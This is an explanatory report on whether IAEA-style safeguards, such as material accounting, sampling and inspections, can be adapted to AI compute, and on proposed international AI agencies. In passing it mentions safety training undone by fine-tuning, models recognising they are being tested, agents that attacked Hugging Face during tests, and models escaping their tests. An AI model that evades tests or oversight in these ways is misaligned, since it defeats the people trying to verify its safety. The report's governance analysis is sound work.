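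For decades inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared. They then discovered undeclared material and activities in some states whose declared sites were under safeguards. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model agreement giving inspectors more information and wider access. Any similar regime for AI would also have to verify both, and completeness is harder to verify because inspectors have to look for things that nobody has declared.

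### How much matters, and how soon

Counting nuclear material is useful only if inspectors know how much is dangerous. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The amounts below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

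| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium already separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The 25 kg refers only to uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains that much, as does 125 kg enriched to 20%.

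The detection goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. But the IAEA estimates that plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form would take only seven to ten days, so an inspector could meet the one-month goal and still be too late. The goal remains in use, and the IAEA (2025) cited it for highly enriched uranium in a letter to Iran.

Critics also think the quantities are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the IAEA should cut them by a factor of about eight, to 1 kg for plutonium, because a skilled designer needs less material. Both sides still agree that physics sets some minimum.

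Once inspectors have a significant quantity, they can calculate how much checking to do. Suppose a store holds *N* sealed containers, and a thief would have to empty *D* of them to collect a significant quantity. If inspectors will accept a probability β of missing the theft, the number of containers they must measure is

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

With 100 containers of 2 kg each, a thief who wants 8 kg of plutonium must empty four. For a 90% chance of catching this, β is 0.1 and inspectors must check *n* = 44 containers. For a 20% chance, which the IAEA has used as its "low" level, six are enough. The thief could instead take 80 grams from every container, and inspectors would then need much more precise measurements.

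### Balancing the books

Sampling works well for sealed containers, but a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, handles much of its material as liquid in pipes and tanks. Operators there rely on a balance equation. It gives the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the amount that the records show should be present. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If staff measure only 570 kg, MUF is 30 kg, or nearly four significant quantities.

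This does not mean that anyone has stolen plutonium. In a store of countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure should be investigated. In a plant that handles liquids or powders, the IAEA expects a gap because every measurement is slightly off. For plutonium reprocessing, its 2001 glossary gives an expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 1% of the material processed. For this plant that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Measurement error alone would produce a gap of at least 30 kg, in either direction, in about seven years out of ten.

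Inspectors must therefore set a threshold for raising the alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is about 132 kg. A thief who took 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. The chance of detection would reach 90% only if the thief took about 234 kg, enough for 29 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

Balancing the plant's material accounts more often helps. If the plant did so every month and the 1% error still held, the monthly uncertainty would be under 7 kg, less than one significant quantity. But some errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, persist from month to month and add up over the year, and they could conceal a series of small thefts.

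Gaps this large do occur. In January 2003 Dawn reported that Japan's Tokai plant, which had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, was 206 kg short of the amount originally estimated. An official blamed most of the difference on poor measurement and miscalculation, which is plausible, since 206 kg is only about 3% of the total. But if some plutonium had been diverted, the accounts alone could not have shown it. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that large commercial plants of this kind should be forbidden unless there are highly credible assurances against diversion. The IAEA responds by adding seals, cameras and design checks, so that a thief has to defeat several measures at once.

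### Counting chips and compute

In most AI versions of safeguards, specialised chips take the place of plutonium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls them "the fundamental substrate of AI development" and starts with how to locate them. States would declare their large data centres, and operators would list their chips by serial number. Inspectors would visit to check the lists and use logs from the machines to estimate how much training compute each site had used. A compute threshold would replace the significant quantity. The European Union's AI Act already has such a threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can contest this (Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

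To see how this might work, take a data centre that should hold 100,000 chips. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training uses 40% of this capacity in practice. Inspectors count 99,200 chips, so 800 are missing. Running for a year somewhere else, those 800 chips would perform

800 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

On these assumptions, 800 chips running for a year are one "significant quantity" under the European threshold. They are under 1% of the site's stock, but inspectors would notice their loss far more easily than the loss of a similar fraction of plutonium from a reprocessing plant, because chips can be counted instead of weighed. By the sampling formula above, an inspector who asked to see 288 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes that the operator can't pass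 off dummies or borrow chips from another site for the inspection. Nuclear inspectors worry about both tricks, and unique identifiers that are hard to forge would help against either.

Compute is harder to account for than chips because, like the liquid in the pipes, it has to be measured rather than counted. The same data centre can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A 1% error in its logs would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to hide a training run above the European threshold of 10²⁵. With all its chips on one job, the site would reach that threshold in about three days, so monthly inspections would usually miss a run in progress. Inspectors would need continuous records that the operator couldn't alter.

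### Krawec's mapping of the IAEA's tools

Most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" concern the agency as a whole. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, asks which of the agency's working methods could be reused, and takes no side in those arguments. Krawec lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and sorts them by whether the information comes from the state itself, the agency's own inspections, or elsewhere, such as news reports. For each tool, Krawec looks for one counterpart in model development and another in compute. Krawec assesses feasibility by considering how complex the tool would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could be running within about a year.

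Three of the tools get a detailed discussion, and they come out very differently.

| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Public database of model releases, research, patents, chip shipments and leaks | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more than the law requires, such as incident reports and audit results | Medium |
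| Physical Inventory Listing | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

The Open Source Information System is an internal IAEA database. Software searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology, adds new material twice a day, labels it by country and facility, and ranks it by likely relevance. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting labels and discarding useless material. Krawec rates a similar system for AI highly because independent researchers could build one without permission from any government or company.

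Under the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, states give the IAEA more information than they have to, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, and may report monthly or quarterly where the formal requirement is annual. Krawec sees the start of an AI equivalent in the system cards that developers already publish. The AI equivalent gets a medium rating because it depends on companies remaining willing to report, though the threat of legislation might encourage them.

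The balance equation depends on the inventory listing. Krawec considers an AI version of this listing sound in principle but rates it low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the paper gives no formula for combining the criteria. Among these three tools, those that oblige developers to cooperate more are rated less feasible, and the least feasible is the closest to what makes safeguards work. The IAEA treats material accountancy as its fundamental measure and uses open sources to check it. Without an official inventory, a public database could not serve as that kind of check, because there would be no official record to compare it with. It could still be worth building, since governments could use reports of an unexplained data centre or a diverted shipment to decide where to look. Krawec also recommends collecting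 information from several independent sources so that each can be used to find errors in the others. That advice applies whether or not chips resemble uranium.

### Testing the analogy

Safeguards need a material that is scarce, countable and indispensable, and inspectors must know how much of it is dangerous. The case for compute accounting is strongest on scarcity. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), but they accept that chip production is concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan, they write, makes most of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. Inspecting a few factories and two countries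 would therefore cover most advanced chip production and AI computing capacity.

Horowitz and Kahn reply that the concentration is temporary and the controls leak. They are right about the leaks. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months and that the US Department of Justice had broken up by December 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, or over six "significant quantities" by the calculation above. But few people see nuclear smuggling as a reason to stop counting plutonium, and chip smuggling counts more against existing export controls than against accounting, because no worldwide register exists that would show the chips as missing.

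The ease of copying model weights weakens the analogy more. The balance equation works because matter can't be in two places at once, so plutonium that reaches a secret laboratory must be missing from somewhere else. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Every chip is present, every operation is in the log, and the equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero.

Many developers publish their weights on purpose. According to Gomes, Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free software lets people run compressed versions of some of them on home computers. No inspectorate could recall those copies. Running a frontier model for many users, or thousands of agents at once, still takes a lot of chips. Accounting for chips could therefore limit the scale at which someone uses a stolen model, but could not establish who has it.

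Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²³ in a little over four years, and eight chips could do the work that now needs 800. An inspectorate can plausibly keep track of data centres with thousands of chips, but eight chips fit in a single server. Bomb designers have also learned to use less plutonium, which is why critics want lower significant quantities, but physics rules out a bomb made with only a few grams.

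**Compute after training.** Developers also use compute after the main training run, both to train the model further for particular tasks and to let it work on a problem for longer, which often improves its answers. A threshold for the original training run misses much of this compute. It also misses small changes with large effects. Gomes cites 2024 work by Qi and colleagues, who undid the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Compute accounting would not detect a modification that small.

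Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, or whether any fixed amount does, whereas the 8 kg figure for plutonium is based on an understanding of how bombs work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that countries would ideally approve AI projects based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but it uses compute thresholds because the science of AI safety is not yet good enough for that. A model trained with twice the compute may be only slightly more capable, and a smaller one may be more dangerous if its developer trained it for hacking. Horowitz and Kahn argue that having even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

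Horowitz and Kahn are among those who object to the nuclear comparison because AI has uses throughout the economy. The objection matters here because inspectors need to tell peaceful use from forbidden use. With uranium, the enrichment level helps them do so, since a power station normally has no need of 90% enrichment. Inspectors have no similar evidence for chips, because the same ones can train a medical model or a hacking model, and one finished model may be good at both.

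A cap on training compute avoids this problem by limiting every large run, whatever its purpose. This differs from nuclear safeguards, which let a state build as many power stations as it likes provided inspectors can check them. Even a developer with an entirely peaceful project would have to stop at the cap. People who think that any sufficiently large run is dangerous will accept this restriction, but others will probably see it as a ban presented as an inspection regime.

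### What supporters reply

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) argues that compute, though an indirect measure of risk, is the best trigger available because officials can measure it objectively and act before a dangerous ability appears. Tests of a finished model come later and can't detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. The paper proposes a global register of chips, records of each chip's owners, identity checks on buyers, and hardware limits that would stop a chip from taking part in a run above the threshold. It concedes that some of these measures, especially the hardware changes, are not ready for use.

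The proposed answer to falling compute requirements is to keep revising the threshold. Experts would give models a broad set of ability tests, and when a model matched earlier ones with less compute, regulators would lower the limit. This is a reasonable way to keep a proxy up to date, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous. But it brings back some of the problems of testing that compute was meant to avoid, so the proposal includes a large safety margin. It also can't continue indefinitely, because each cut brings more ordinary computers under the rules. The approach would give governments more time, perhaps several years, and its value depends on how they use it.

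Because model weights can be copied, Gomes proposes building controls into the chips that run them. With attestation, a chip produces a signed record of its work, which an inspector can check without relying on the operator's word. Developers could then keep publishing weights while authorities watched for large unapproved uses. This fits the problem better than a ban on publication, since weights already in circulation would still need hardware to run. But the proposal doesn't cover chips already in use that lack this mechanism, and Gomes acknowledges that this older hardware and the protection of civil liberties are both unresolved problems. Small models on home computers would also largely escape monitoring.

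Other supporters argue that critics overestimate the technical difficulty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), an Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds workable ways to verify some international agreements. However, it expects severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. This distinction is sensible, because a large data centre stays in one place and its owner can prepare it for inspection, while few armies would let foreign inspectors examine the software in their drones.

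### What the accounts would show

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* examines ten ways of checking compliance, from methods that need little or no access to the suspected country to devices built into chips. All ten are aimed at unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres, the violations that accounting is suited to detecting. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would draw more than 100 megawatts of electricity, give off nearly all of it as heat, and need chips that some factory had recorded making. Satellites, electricity records and a chip register would give inspectors three largely separate chances to notice it. A site with 800 chips would use about a megawatt and could pass for an ordinary industrial building, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on the register.

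If two governments agreed not to train models above a certain size, this kind of checking could give each reasonable confidence that the other was not running a very large secret project. That would be valuable because fear of such a project is one of the main reasons for refusing to slow down. The confidence would shrink as models needed less compute to reach a given ability.

Accounting would reveal much less about a model that its developer had declared. Inspectors could confirm where the developer trained it and roughly how much compute it took, but they could not infer from this whether it would give a patient the wrong dose, help someone build a weapon or break out of a test. In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's tests, on computing power the company knew it was using, so an inspector counting its chips that week should have found none missing.

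## Proposed international agencies for AI

The IAEA can inspect a country's nuclear material because the country has agreed to it by treaty, but no treaty gives anyone a similar right over frontier AI. Since 2023, scholars, companies and heads of government have proposed new international bodies to fill this gap, often under the label "an IAEA for AI". The proposed bodies would have very different powers. One would mostly collect evidence and advise governments, while another would run the only laboratory in the world allowed to train the most advanced models.

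| Power | What the agency could do | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| To report | Collect evidence about risks and publish it | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| To set standards | Write common tests and safety rules for states to adopt | IAEA, for the safety of nuclear plants |
| To certify | Judge whether a country regulates its own industry properly | International Civil Aviation Organization |
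| To inspect | Send its own staff into sites | IAEA, for nuclear material |
| To restrict supply | Decide which countries may buy an essential input | Export rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| To build | Do the research itself | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |

Most proposals combine several of these powers. Those lower in the table generally require governments to give up more.

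### What people mean by an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's leaders have repeatedly compared a proposed AI agency to existing bodies, though not always the same one. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described an authority that could inspect AI projects above a certain size or ability, require audits and restrict how developers released their systems. The Pope and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also took up the idea that year. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield concedes that nobody had a substantive design at the time, which made the idea easy to criticise.

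Altman invoked the IAEA again at a summit in New Delhi in 2026. *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence”* (Kalak, 2026) reports that he now wanted a body to coordinate risk assessment and transparency. In May, OpenAI backed a US-led governance body with China as a member. *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says the body would probably develop safety benchmarks, share information about vulnerabilities and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. In July, Altman proposed a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. As reported, none of the 2026 versions includes the right to inspect that he and his colleagues had called for in 2023.

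Simon Chesterman, a professor at the National University of Singapore, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had both served on a UN advisory body on AI, replied to the July proposal in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). They object that Altman left out the UN, the one forum where every country has a seat. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency; Belfield uses almost exactly the same name for a much stronger body. Others use the nuclear comparison with no particular agency in mind. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reports that Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, called in September for governments to regulate AI the same way as nuclear weapons.

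### Reporting and setting standards

Chesterman and Hall's agency would maintain a shared body of evidence and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also train regulators for countries that lack them and give governments a trusted place to exchange warnings. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start the agency without waiting for a universal treaty, and Chesterman and Hall suggest members including Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but neither could delay its launch.

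Some of the groundwork already exists in the institutes that several governments have set up to test frontier models. These institutes work together through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Belfield explains that if they agree on the best way to test for some danger, and each government then requires that test at home, the result is in effect an international standard.

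This kind of agency is the easiest to create, because no government has to admit foreign inspectors. But it depends on information from companies, most of which are in the two countries the coalition could start without. Members could demand that information as a condition of selling in their markets. The European Union could probably do so effectively, but a small country could not do it alone.

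### Certifying whole countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would check governments, which would in turn check companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such plans, describes the proposal's main features. The organisation would certify countries that met its standards. Firms would need a licence to train a model above a compute threshold, and cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to unlicensed firms. Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. To keep its certificate, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

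The idea of an international agency that oversees national regulators, which in turn oversee AI companies, comes from aviation, shipping and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, and those authorities inspect the airlines. The International Maritime Organization sets rules for ships, and national governments enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of doing business there. None of the three organizations needs many inspectors, and companies don't have to show their trade secrets to foreign officials.

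The trade penalty works best on a country that needs its trading partners more than they need it. The United States has no general licence for frontier models, so it could well fail certification. Other countries would then have to restrict trade with the firms that make most of the leading models, and few would be willing to. Scholefield and colleagues argue that if the United States and China joined, almost every other country would have a powerful reason to follow. The design therefore depends on persuading the United States and China to join, even though the penalty puts the least pressure on them.

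### Inspecting companies and data centres

Belfield's International AI Agency would monitor individual companies and data centres, although Belfield regards the contrast with Trager's certification as a matter of degree. It would develop safety standards, check compliance, and promote research and access to AI. The last of these copies the IAEA's "dual mandate" to spread the benefits of nuclear energy as well as prevent its military use. It gives countries without a frontier developer something in return for joining. Belfield sets out five stages:

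1. National AI institutes test new frontier models and share what they find.
2. The institutes agree on common methods, exchange data and divide up research.
3. Governments use regular AI summits to settle risk thresholds and turn them into standards, ideally with a permanent secretariat to follow up.
4. The agency starts to monitor from a distance. It compares what companies do with what they promised, and uses cryptographic methods that can show whether chips are busy without revealing what they are working on.
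5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, they might examine only a random selection of chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

Belfield expected the first stage to take place in 2025, and the institutes have since done much of the testing and some of the joint work. There has been less progress on the national laws that the agency was supposed to harmonise. Belfield counted on an American executive order requiring developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No international body has begun the monitoring or the visits.

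### A treaty with a power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only while auditors were satisfied with the risk. Government AI institutes would set and revise the threshold and test models during development, with access to the models' internal workings. They could also ask the developer for a safety case. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible for the developer would have to pause the work.

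Accredited private firms would audit security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing each used. Customs records, satellite images and site inspections would help expose undeclared projects. Ideally the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

The power to pause AI development depends on reliable tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this, citing UK AISI's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Since a failed test is much stronger evidence of danger than a passed test is of safety, institutes would find it easier to justify a pause than letting work continue. They would also need to be confident enough to halt a multibillion-dollar project over a few bad test results, and the government enforcing the pause would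 often be the one that benefits most from the project.

There is also little agreement on where to set the threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ operations, the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵, and the revoked American order used 10²⁶. By Belfield's figures, the lowest of these would have covered OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, which took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, while the highest would have missed GPT-4, released in 2023, which took about 2 × 10²⁵.

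### Withholding chips

Belfield would pair the International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement to make countries cooperate with inspections. The agreement is modelled on an article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that makes nuclear exports conditional on IAEA safeguards. Countries that produce advanced AI chips would sell them in large numbers only to countries that followed the agency's rules. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again.

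Exporters have more leverage over chips than over nuclear equipment. Belfield reports that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has six to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in chip production have one to three. The essential firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement could begin with five governments. Stockpiling would not help buyers for long, because newer chips soon outclass old ones. The rules would not affect ordinary electronics, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip.

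Belfield would start with a chip registry much like the one that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Six companies could supply most of its entries: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last registered holder of a missing chip would be accountable for it. Later, manufacturers would build controls into the chips, including one that slows or stops a chip unless it regularly receives a signed permission.

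Chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted computer would send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip 8,000 km farther away than its owner claimed would take longer by

(2 × 8,000 km) ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.08 seconds

The delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China would be far longer than the few microseconds Belfield gives, and so much easier to measure. An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a distant chip can't pass for a nearby one unless someone has copied its secret key.

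Belfield admits that a Secure Chips Agreement would antagonise China and encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and research into training with less compute. Belfield replies that American export controls already have these effects, and that the agreement, unlike the controls, would give China a way to regain access to chips. However, Belfield also expects the agency to start as a group of American allies without China. China could then earn access only if the agency agreed to inspect a non-member or later let China join.

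### Building AI in one laboratory

Under the most ambitious proposals, governments would build the most advanced AI together and forbid anyone else from doing so. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes two well-known versions. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, imagined an "Island", a highly secure international facility for research on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has supported a "CERN for AI" that would operate during the last few years before AI matches human abilities across the board.

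Other proposals set specific compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues summarise a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve models trained with more than 10²³ operations for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban any above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) with a monopoly on models above 10²⁴. Bilge's ceiling is only a quarter higher than the compute Belfield gives for GPT-4. Companies have since trained models with much more compute than GPT-4, so such a treaty would now have to raise the ceiling or deal with models already in use.

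A single laboratory could take its time over safety because it would have no lawful competitor. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing dual-use technologies* that it might also attract scientists who would not want to work for an agency that only polices others. But governments would still need inspectors to find secret projects elsewhere, so the laboratory would add to the work of verification. Its own models could also escape their tests, so Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from their treaty. Wasil adds that the arrangement would not last forever, because agreements weaken as governments and interests change. The scientists might have ten years, or fifty, to learn how to build such systems safely.

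Belfield proposes a joint project with fewer members, led by the United States with allied governments and companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that went well, and later absorb the remaining projects. The argument is based on cost. Belfield calculated that, if trends continued, a data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, which few companies could afford. A shared project might also be more legitimate than one run by a technology giant or a single state. However, it would leave China to build its own, at least until the last stage, when Belfield envisages agreements with adversaries. Until then, the project could intensify the race that Hogarth's version is meant to end.

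### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have considered an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. During the Second World War the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to plan for international control of atomic energy. The Baruch Plan of 1946 grew out of an American government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

The terms were hard for Moscow to accept. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history Hatz reviews, also blame the beginning of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics for the failure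 to agree. They still regard 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed ideas that would normally seem naive.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, required much less of the strongest states. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. Everyone else who joined promised never to acquire any and accepted safeguards. In return they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

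This history is discouraging for the proposal of a single laboratory, because every country that is behind would have to stop trying to catch up. It also weakens the comparison between the Secure Chips Agreement and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty let both the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons, even though they were rivals, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement would initially make the United States a supplier and prevent China from buying. A closer parallel to the treaty would be an American–Chinese agreement to keep the most dangerous AI abilities from everyone else, which both governments might find attractive and most others would resent.

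### What inspectors could and could not do

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then established that Iran had violated its obligations, and the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying at first, according to the IAEA's reports, but complied less as the sanctions grew.

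Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while bombs were falling on Iran. He points out that hardly anyone doubted the inspectors' main findings, but this did not prevent the attack. He thinks the 2015 agreement might have done so had it survived, because it kept Iran about a year away from a bomb and so left time to negotiate. The United States and Israel also apparently disagreed about whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, and inspectors could not settle the question. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects it to arise with AI. An agency could keep track of the ten largest data centres but would struggle to discover that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down research.

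Syria's case shows how a powerful ally can shield a state that violates a treaty. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, can conduct a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice at another member's request, and the accused state may not refuse. Formally, this is a stronger power than most proposals would give an AI agency. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights as a member in 2021, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria.

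Russia itself has been even harder to hold to account. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and came under American sanctions, but the OPCW considered the evidence too weak and opened no official inspection. In August 2022 Russia had already halted inspections under New START, its treaty with the United States limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. Both sides said they would keep to the limits, but they could no longer properly check each other's compliance.

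An AI agency built like the IAEA would send its most serious findings to the UN Security Council, where the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have a veto. The agency could put real pressure on a middle-sized country with a secret data centre, but it could do little more than publicise a violation by either of those two powers.

Inspections are still useful because they can make violations public. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal means of verification, and the Soviet Union, while a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff from 1973 to 1991. The world learned of the programme from defectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly because it thought violators could still hide their work. Belfield adds that American drug companies, wanting to protect their trade secrets, had lobbied against inspections,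 and AI developers would have the same motive.

Wasil and colleagues deliberately picked cases of non-compliance, so their study can't show how often inspections deter cheating, though they mention decades of relatively strong compliance between the crises. Belfield disputes some critics' description of the IAEA as a failed model, replying that most assessments judge it remarkably successful and that it has grown from limited checks on research and small power reactors into an organisation with 178 members. Wasil and colleagues accept that the inspectors provided valuable information, but caution that agreements last only as long as the leading powers want them to.

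### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that governments agree enough about AI's dangers to found an agency, since no event has demonstrated those dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Belfield answers that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will provide the evidence to settle how serious the threat is. Political attention has grown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But leaders who share these concerns can still disagree about what to restrict, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, makes test results less decisive than Belfield hoped in 2024.

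Private companies pose another difficulty, because they build the leading models and an international agency deals mainly with states. Chesterman and Hall consider this a bigger problem than rivalry with China, since every government is trying to oversee technology in private hands. Belfield points out that frontier development involves only five to ten very large companies, and that governments could make these companies' access to chips depend on cooperation. That would probably work where a government is willing to use the threat, but a government that sees its companies as a national advantage may prefer not to.

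**Speed.** By Belfield's count, the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to adopt its model agreement on inspections, in the early 1970s. On the same timetable, an AI agency founded in 2027 would reach that point in 2040. Belfield replies that an agency can grow in stages and would not have to monitor constantly, because a new generation of frontier models appears only every one or two years. That interval fits 2024 better than 2026, when Anthropic released new versions only weeks apart. Brundage raises the more worrying possibility that a dangerous change to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, compared with a year in Iran's case. He suggests using AI auditors to keep up, but they would have to be more dependable than the AI agents that helped METR investigate the Hugging Face intrusion.

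Critics also object that an agency would entrench inequality between states. Belfield accepts that a Secure Chips Agreement would invite the complaint often made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides the world into countries that may have a technology and countries that may not. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but lacked an effective regime for frontier AI when Belfield wrote, might resent the agreement most. Belfield proposes to address this through the dual mandate, which would give members help with skills, computing power and public projects. This could make membership worthwhile for many countries but would not give them much say over the rules.

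allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, thinks a country buying access to an AI model should be able to cut it off in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. She also thinks a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacks a bank in Barbados. A small state could write both terms into a contract without waiting for an international agency, provided the developer wanted its business enough to accept them.

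### What governments have agreed

By December 2026 governments had agreed to talk about AI, to share some research and to open a channel for incidents, but no international body could inspect a frontier developer or stop a training run. The AI treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024 covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but did not create an inspectorate. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first meeting in Geneva in July. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries taking part had never joined an international discussion of AI before.

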